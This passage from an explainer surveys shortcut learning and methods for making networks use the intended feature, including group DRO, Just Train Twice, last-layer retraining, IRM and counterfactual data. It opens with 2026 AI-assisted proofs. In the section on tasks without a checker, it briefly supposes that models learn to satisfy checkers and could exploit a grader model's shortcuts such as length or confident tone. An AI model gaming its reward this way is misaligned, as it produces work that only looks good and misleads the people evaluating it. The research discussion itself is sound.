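The strongest evidence that language models do not rely only on shortcuts comes from mathematical results in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts six months of these results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released 706 significant results together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

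A model could not have copied these solutions, since nobody had found them. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. A proof cannot pass this check by merely resembling correct ones, so a rule such as "use every number in the question" would not produce a valid proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

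But a published proof reveals little about how often a model's ideas are right. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some lemma only once in 1,000 attempts. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%,$$

and a checker will pick it out. Mathematicians see the success and not the thousands of failures. The model still needs real skill to reach even one in 1,000, since random lines of Lean would practically never form a proof. A person can also supply direction. In Alpöge's account, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

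The Riemann proof also leaves open whether Claude found a compact new abstraction or assembled a huge number of narrow arguments. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians are still looking for the ideas in it. The answer bears on whether the same ability will carry over to other problems.

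### Tasks without a checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI's success on tasks where success is easy to verify carries over easily to open-ended tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on the two. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

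METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete was still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

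Shortcuts could explain the gap. A model may have learned what satisfies checkers instead of what makes work good, and the difference shows once a person judges the result. A simpler possible explanation is that models have had much less effective practice on open-ended tasks, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tests by Kapoor and colleagues and by METR cannot distinguish between these explanations because they did not vary the training.

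Developers could extend reinforcement learning to such tasks by having another model grade the work. That would provide the missing practice, but the grader is also a neural network and may judge essays or research plans by shortcuts, such as length or a confident tone. Training would then reward the model for exploiting those shortcuts.

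## Can training be made to favour the intended solution?

If the shortcut and the core feature agree on every training example, nothing in those examples favours the core feature, as Geirhos and colleagues point out about the stars and moons. Any method that favours the intended solution must therefore use information from outside those examples. In the stars and moons case, a convolutional architecture could supply it by making location hard to use. Most other methods get it from people or from extra data.

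| Method | What it needs besides ordinary labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Train for the worst group | The group of every training example |
| Train again on early mistakes | Group labels for a small validation set |
| Retrain the last layer | A small dataset in which the shortcut is useless |
| Look for stable correlations | Data from several sources, with the source of each example recorded |
| Train models that disagree | Unlabelled examples from the new conditions, then a few labels |
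| Change the data | Someone who knows which cue to break |

Training to improve the worst-performing group and retraining on early mistakes also require some minority examples in the training data, because neither method can give extra weight to a group with no examples.

### Training for the worst group

Researchers test many of these methods on a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the ocean. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures.

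| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that looked only at the background would get 95% of these pictures right and all 240 minority pictures wrong. Ordinary training hardly penalises this, because it minimises the average loss over all $N$ examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

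Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now matter more than the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever their average loss is higher.

The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then updates the network by gradient descent on the weighted loss. If one group's loss stayed at 2 and another's at 0.1, 100 updates with $\eta_q=0.01$ would make the first group's weight about 6.7 times the second's.

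The new objective was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and satisfies both objectives. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or penalising large weights much more strongly. On Waterbirds, the stronger penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% but lowered that of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that cannot memorise the exceptions has to use the core feature or get the exceptions wrong, and getting them wrong adds little to the average loss.

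Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. Equal sampling, a simpler method that draws equally often from every group, reached 88.0%. But on MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the group weights in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts them during training to emphasise the groups on which the network does worst.

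Group DRO requires someone to name the shortcut and label every training example for it, but the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, researchers replaced the gender labels with labels for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

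### Training again on early mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes as a substitute for group labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, repeating the collected examples many times.

This works if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that its early mistakes come largely from the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption had little theoretical support, but they prove that the shortcut develops first in the XOR task. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower with much less or much more training. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, so it makes few mistakes to collect.

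Training can be made to favour the intended solution by giving more weight to examples that the shortcut gets wrong. "Just Train Twice" (Liu et al., 2021) trains one model, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with those examples upweighted. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 72.6% with standard training to 86.7%. The first model misclassified 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the collected examples but only 1.2% of the training set.

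The published figures also imply that about half of the collected examples were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7% when they were not repeated. The method therefore corrects for class imbalance as well as reliance on the background.

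The method still needs some group labels. The researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Two other methods that need no group labels during training also did much worse when tuned without them.

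A small number of group labels may be enough. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation pictures, a tenth of the original number. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels and no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

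### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO and training twice both change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this may be unnecessary, because networks trained in the ordinary way often learn to represent the core feature but underuse it. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested each one on birds against ordinary backgrounds and against plain grey.

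| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds in the wrong habitat, and it usually misclassified the hardest group of such birds. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds. It could evidently tell the birds apart, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

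These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before they saw Waterbirds. To avoid this, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, similar to the digit-and-vehicle images in Shah and colleagues' study of simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. But if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a simple classifier could still accurately identify its class from the network's last layer of features.

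This suggests a cheap remedy. If $\phi(x)$ is the activity just before the last layer, the output is $w\cdot\phi(x)$. Kirichenko and colleagues train the network as usual, discard $w$ and keep everything else fixed. They then fit a new $w$ to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group by minimising

$$\sum_i\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

In a balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so weight on background features does not help. The second term pushes those weights to exactly zero. The researchers repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

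They compared worst-group accuracy with published results for other methods. In CivilComments, one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is to rely on whether it mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training again on early mistakes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
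| Discarding data until the groups are equal | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO and doesn't need group labels for the training set. It does need them for the validation set, which it also uses to fit the new weights. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size works surprisingly well on Waterbirds, though it leaves only 224 training pictures, 56 in each of four groups. It probably works only because the network has already learned a great deal from ImageNet.

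### When retraining the last layer fails

A new last layer cannot use information that the earlier layers do not provide. When the harder picture was a car or a truck and the digit always matched the label, the new layer could no longer recover the vehicle well. The vehicle was complex to learn and the digit was enough to predict the label, so training did little to make the network learn about vehicles. The new layer could recover the vehicle if the digit mismatched the label in 1% of the training data.

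LaBonte and Muthukumar note that theory has not yet justified the assumption that networks learn both features. In their XOR task with an extremely strong correlation, the weights for the core feature stayed near their random starting size, so a new last layer could make little use of that feature.

Even when the network has learned the core feature, it may have mixed it with the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, while no malignant one did. The researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant pictures so that they could retrain and test the network on malignant lesions with patches.

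| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst before retraining. A different group did worst afterwards, with an accuracy of 77.7%.

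Heatmaps showed that some units responded mainly to the lesion and others to patches or edges. Retraining could separate these units by changing their weights. A third kind responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and otherwise to the patch. If one unit added the core feature and the shortcut, $h_1=c+s$, and another carried the shortcut alone, $h_2=s$, the last layer could recover the core feature as $h_1-h_2$. It cannot do this for a unit that stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch appears. The researchers caution that heatmaps may not be accurate enough to settle what each unit does.

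### Looking for correlations that stay the same

Sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is, but the data come from several hospitals, countries or cameras. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the differences between such sources, which it calls environments. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, this difference suggests that grass does not define a cow. Shuffling the two collections together removes this information.

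They tested the idea on Colored MNIST, where the label depends on a handwritten digit but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The training data came from two environments that differed in how often colour matched the label. For a cue with values $+1$ and $-1$ that is right with probability $p$, the best weight in logistic regression is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Cue | Right in environment 1 | Right in environment 2 | Best weight in 1 | Best weight in 2 |
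|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 1.39 | 2.20 |

Only the digit has the same best weight in both environments. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version multiplies the network's output $\Phi(x)$ by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and minimises

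$$\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If the network relies on colour, its output will be too confident in one environment or too cautious in the other. Changing $w$ would then reduce the loss there, so the derivative is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 17.1% and IRM 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. IRM assumes that the shortcut's reliability varies between environments while the core feature's does not, so two random halves of one dataset would be useless as environments. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property can create new spurious correlations. The theory for linear models requires many environments, though two were enough in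 this experiment.

### Why plain training often did as well

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods for handling new environments, including IRM and group DRO. The study trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, giving every method the same architecture and number of attempts to find good settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

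When the researchers chose settings using validation data from the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the choice of held-out environment. When they chose settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM therefore had settings that worked, but the researchers could not identify them from the training environments' validation data. When the reversed environment is held out, a network that goes by colour scores about 85% in the two training environments, while one that goes by the digit cannot exceed 75%. Choosing settings by accuracy in those environments therefore means rejecting the networks that ignore colour.

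*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that in this hardest case, ordinary training scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and group DRO 21.2%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%. Some methods may therefore do better on this test, but success on one artificial dataset is limited evidence.

The comparison provides less evidence about shortcuts on the other six datasets. Most of them test whether a network can handle a change in style or setting, such as from photographs to cartoons, and the relationship between image and label probably stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons. A larger network and random changes to the images' colour and framing also improved the results of ordinary training.

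In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) offer a theoretical explanation for the similar scores. They argue that performance in a new environment depends mainly on a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple, whichever method achieves it. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, and choosing its settings by holding out one training environment at a time. In the earlier comparison, however, choosing settings this way lowered ordinary training's average from 67.0% to 63.8%, largely because of Colored MNIST.

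### Training models that disagree

A method can learn several rules and let a person choose between them, instead of trying to pick the right one during training. Training many copies of a network with different random seeds is an unreliable way to get different rules, because the copies may all learn the same simple shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the rules differ by training a network with a shared body and usually two output layers, or "heads". Both heads learn to label the training data correctly, but a penalty discourages their answers from being related on unlabelled examples from the conditions where people will use the network.

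Suppose the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled photographs show both animals on both backgrounds equally often. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of these photographs. Knowing one head's answer then doesn't help predict the other's, so the penalty, which measures their mutual information, is zero. Two identical heads have a mutual information of one bit, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers, so the penalty also prevents a head from using the same cue as the other and reversing the answer. A further term keeps a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

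To choose between the heads, the researchers get labels for the photographs on which the two heads disagree most, then keep the more accurate head. One label was sometimes enough, although most experiments used 16. When a shortcut was always right in training, four labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, the method improved worst-group accuracy by over 15% when the researchers tuned it without group labels.

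The method depends on unlabelled data in which the correlation breaks. If every cow in that data also stands on grass, two heads can use different cues and still agree on every example. The method may also fail when there are two shortcuts and only two heads, because each head could learn one shortcut and leave the core feature unused.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues (2022) train a set of models together and penalise them for responding to the same parts of the input, as measured by the gradients of their outputs. This method doesn't need unlabelled data from the new conditions, but someone still has to choose among the models afterwards.

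### Changing the data

When people know the shortcut, they can add training examples where it gives the wrong answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the opinion. Models trained on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, while models trained on both kinds did well on both.

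Each edited example keeps the shortcut feature but changes the label. If a shortcut is always right in the original set and workers edit one example in 10, it is right on 10 of every 11 examples in the enlarged set, or 91%. If they edit every example, it is right only half the time. This assumes that the workers change only what defines the label. Their writing habits may introduce new clues, as happened when crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI.

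For images, a program can make the changes, as it did for the repainted version of ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several ways of using the repainted images. The table shows how often each network classified an image by its shape when shape and texture conflicted, and how well it classified ordinary photographs.

| Training | Chose shape | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
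| Repainted images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both, then photographs again | 20.5% | 76.8% |
| Photographs, then last layer retrained on repainted images | 34.0% | 65.1% |

Training only on repainted images made the network rely much more on shape but lowered its accuracy on photographs, where texture is useful. Adding photographs back restored most of the accuracy, but also most of the preference for texture. Retraining only the last layer changed this preference much less than training the whole network on repainted images did.

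Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object were shortcuts. Methods designed to suppress one shortcut often made networks rely more on the other.

Extending the two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose two shortcuts of equal size always agree and are right 90% of the time, with no other useful feature. Their weights add up to $\ln 9\approx2.2$, so each gets about 1.1. If the designers remove one shortcut, the other's weight doubles to 2.2. A test that checks only the removed shortcut would show an improvement.

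### Applying these methods to language models

The language results in the comparison table come from BERT and are weaker than those for birds. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI to 77.7%, but the groups recorded only whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. That objective does not specifically discourage a network from using word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. Adding examples that break the overlap rule can help, but the benefit may not extend to kinds of sentence that the examples leave out, as McCoy and colleagues found with passives.

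On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues found that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which needs no group labels for training, did about as well as group DRO. This suggests that part of the gain credited to more elaborate methods comes from correcting unequal class sizes.

Group-based methods are harder to apply to large language models. Pretraining has no short list of labels and groups, and a cue that misleads a model in one sentence may be essential in another. Developers can still use these methods when they fine-tune a model for a narrow task, such as detecting toxic comments. For general reasoning, they would first have to decide which changes to a question should not affect the answer.

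The idea behind last-layer retraining may carry over more easily. Qu and Gomes similarly corrected many of Llama 3.3's errors on word problems by strengthening parts of the model that already favoured the right answer. Finding those parts required problems on which the shortcut and the intended method gave different answers.
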